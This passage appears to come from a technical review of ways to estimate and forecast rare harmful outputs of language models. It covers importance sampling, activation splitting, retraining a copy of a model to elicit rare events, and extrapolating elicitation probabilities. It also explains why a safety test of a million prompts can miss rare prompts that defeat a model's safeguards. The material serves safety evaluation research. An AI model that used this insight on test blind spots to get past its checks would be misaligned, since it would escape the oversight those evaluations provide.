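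The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looked at rare inputs instead. It used transformers with one to four layers that always output the highest-scoring token, and estimated how often a particular token would come out on random inputs. To get reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and input type, and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could then run the model only 65,536 times.

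Two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by a method that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated it. All three beat ordinary sampling. But the ranking depended on first adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu point out that, without this adjustment, importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The reference values for these tokens are also rough, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

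Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the activations of the same models. Their estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation, which tended to be too high. That tendency can still make extrapolation the better method when underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of rare events from sampled outputs, after retraining a copy of the model to produce those events more often. They tested events as rare as one in a billion on two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events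 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. This is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a threshold to within a few percent. The tests used events such as the presence of a particular token, which are far easier to recognize than a harmful plan.

### Forecasting from small tests

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst request will be among many more than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test request's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces a given harmful behavior. They convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

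$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b ,$$

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. Extending the line gives the score that one request in n will exceed.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in requests. For the worst of 100,000 requests, −ln p is 4.1, so the forecast elicitation probability is about 1.7%.

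Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings of that answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

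The forecast assumes that the test contains the same kinds of requests as deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) describe how this assumption fails in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in 100 million reliably defeats a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, and its highest scores will not reflect the danger. Ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred such prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

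Angell and colleagues forecast the worst risk on unseen requests more successfully. However, they split 25 paraphrases of each request at random between the test and the simulated deployment, so nearly every request counted as unseen was a new wording of one already in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that the line through its highest test scores also fits the scores in a much larger set. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 in a grid world with rare traps and about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. A gentler form of training reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The training needs its own large sets of prompts that include the rare dangerous kind, so it can't prepare a model for kinds of attack that nobody has collected yet.
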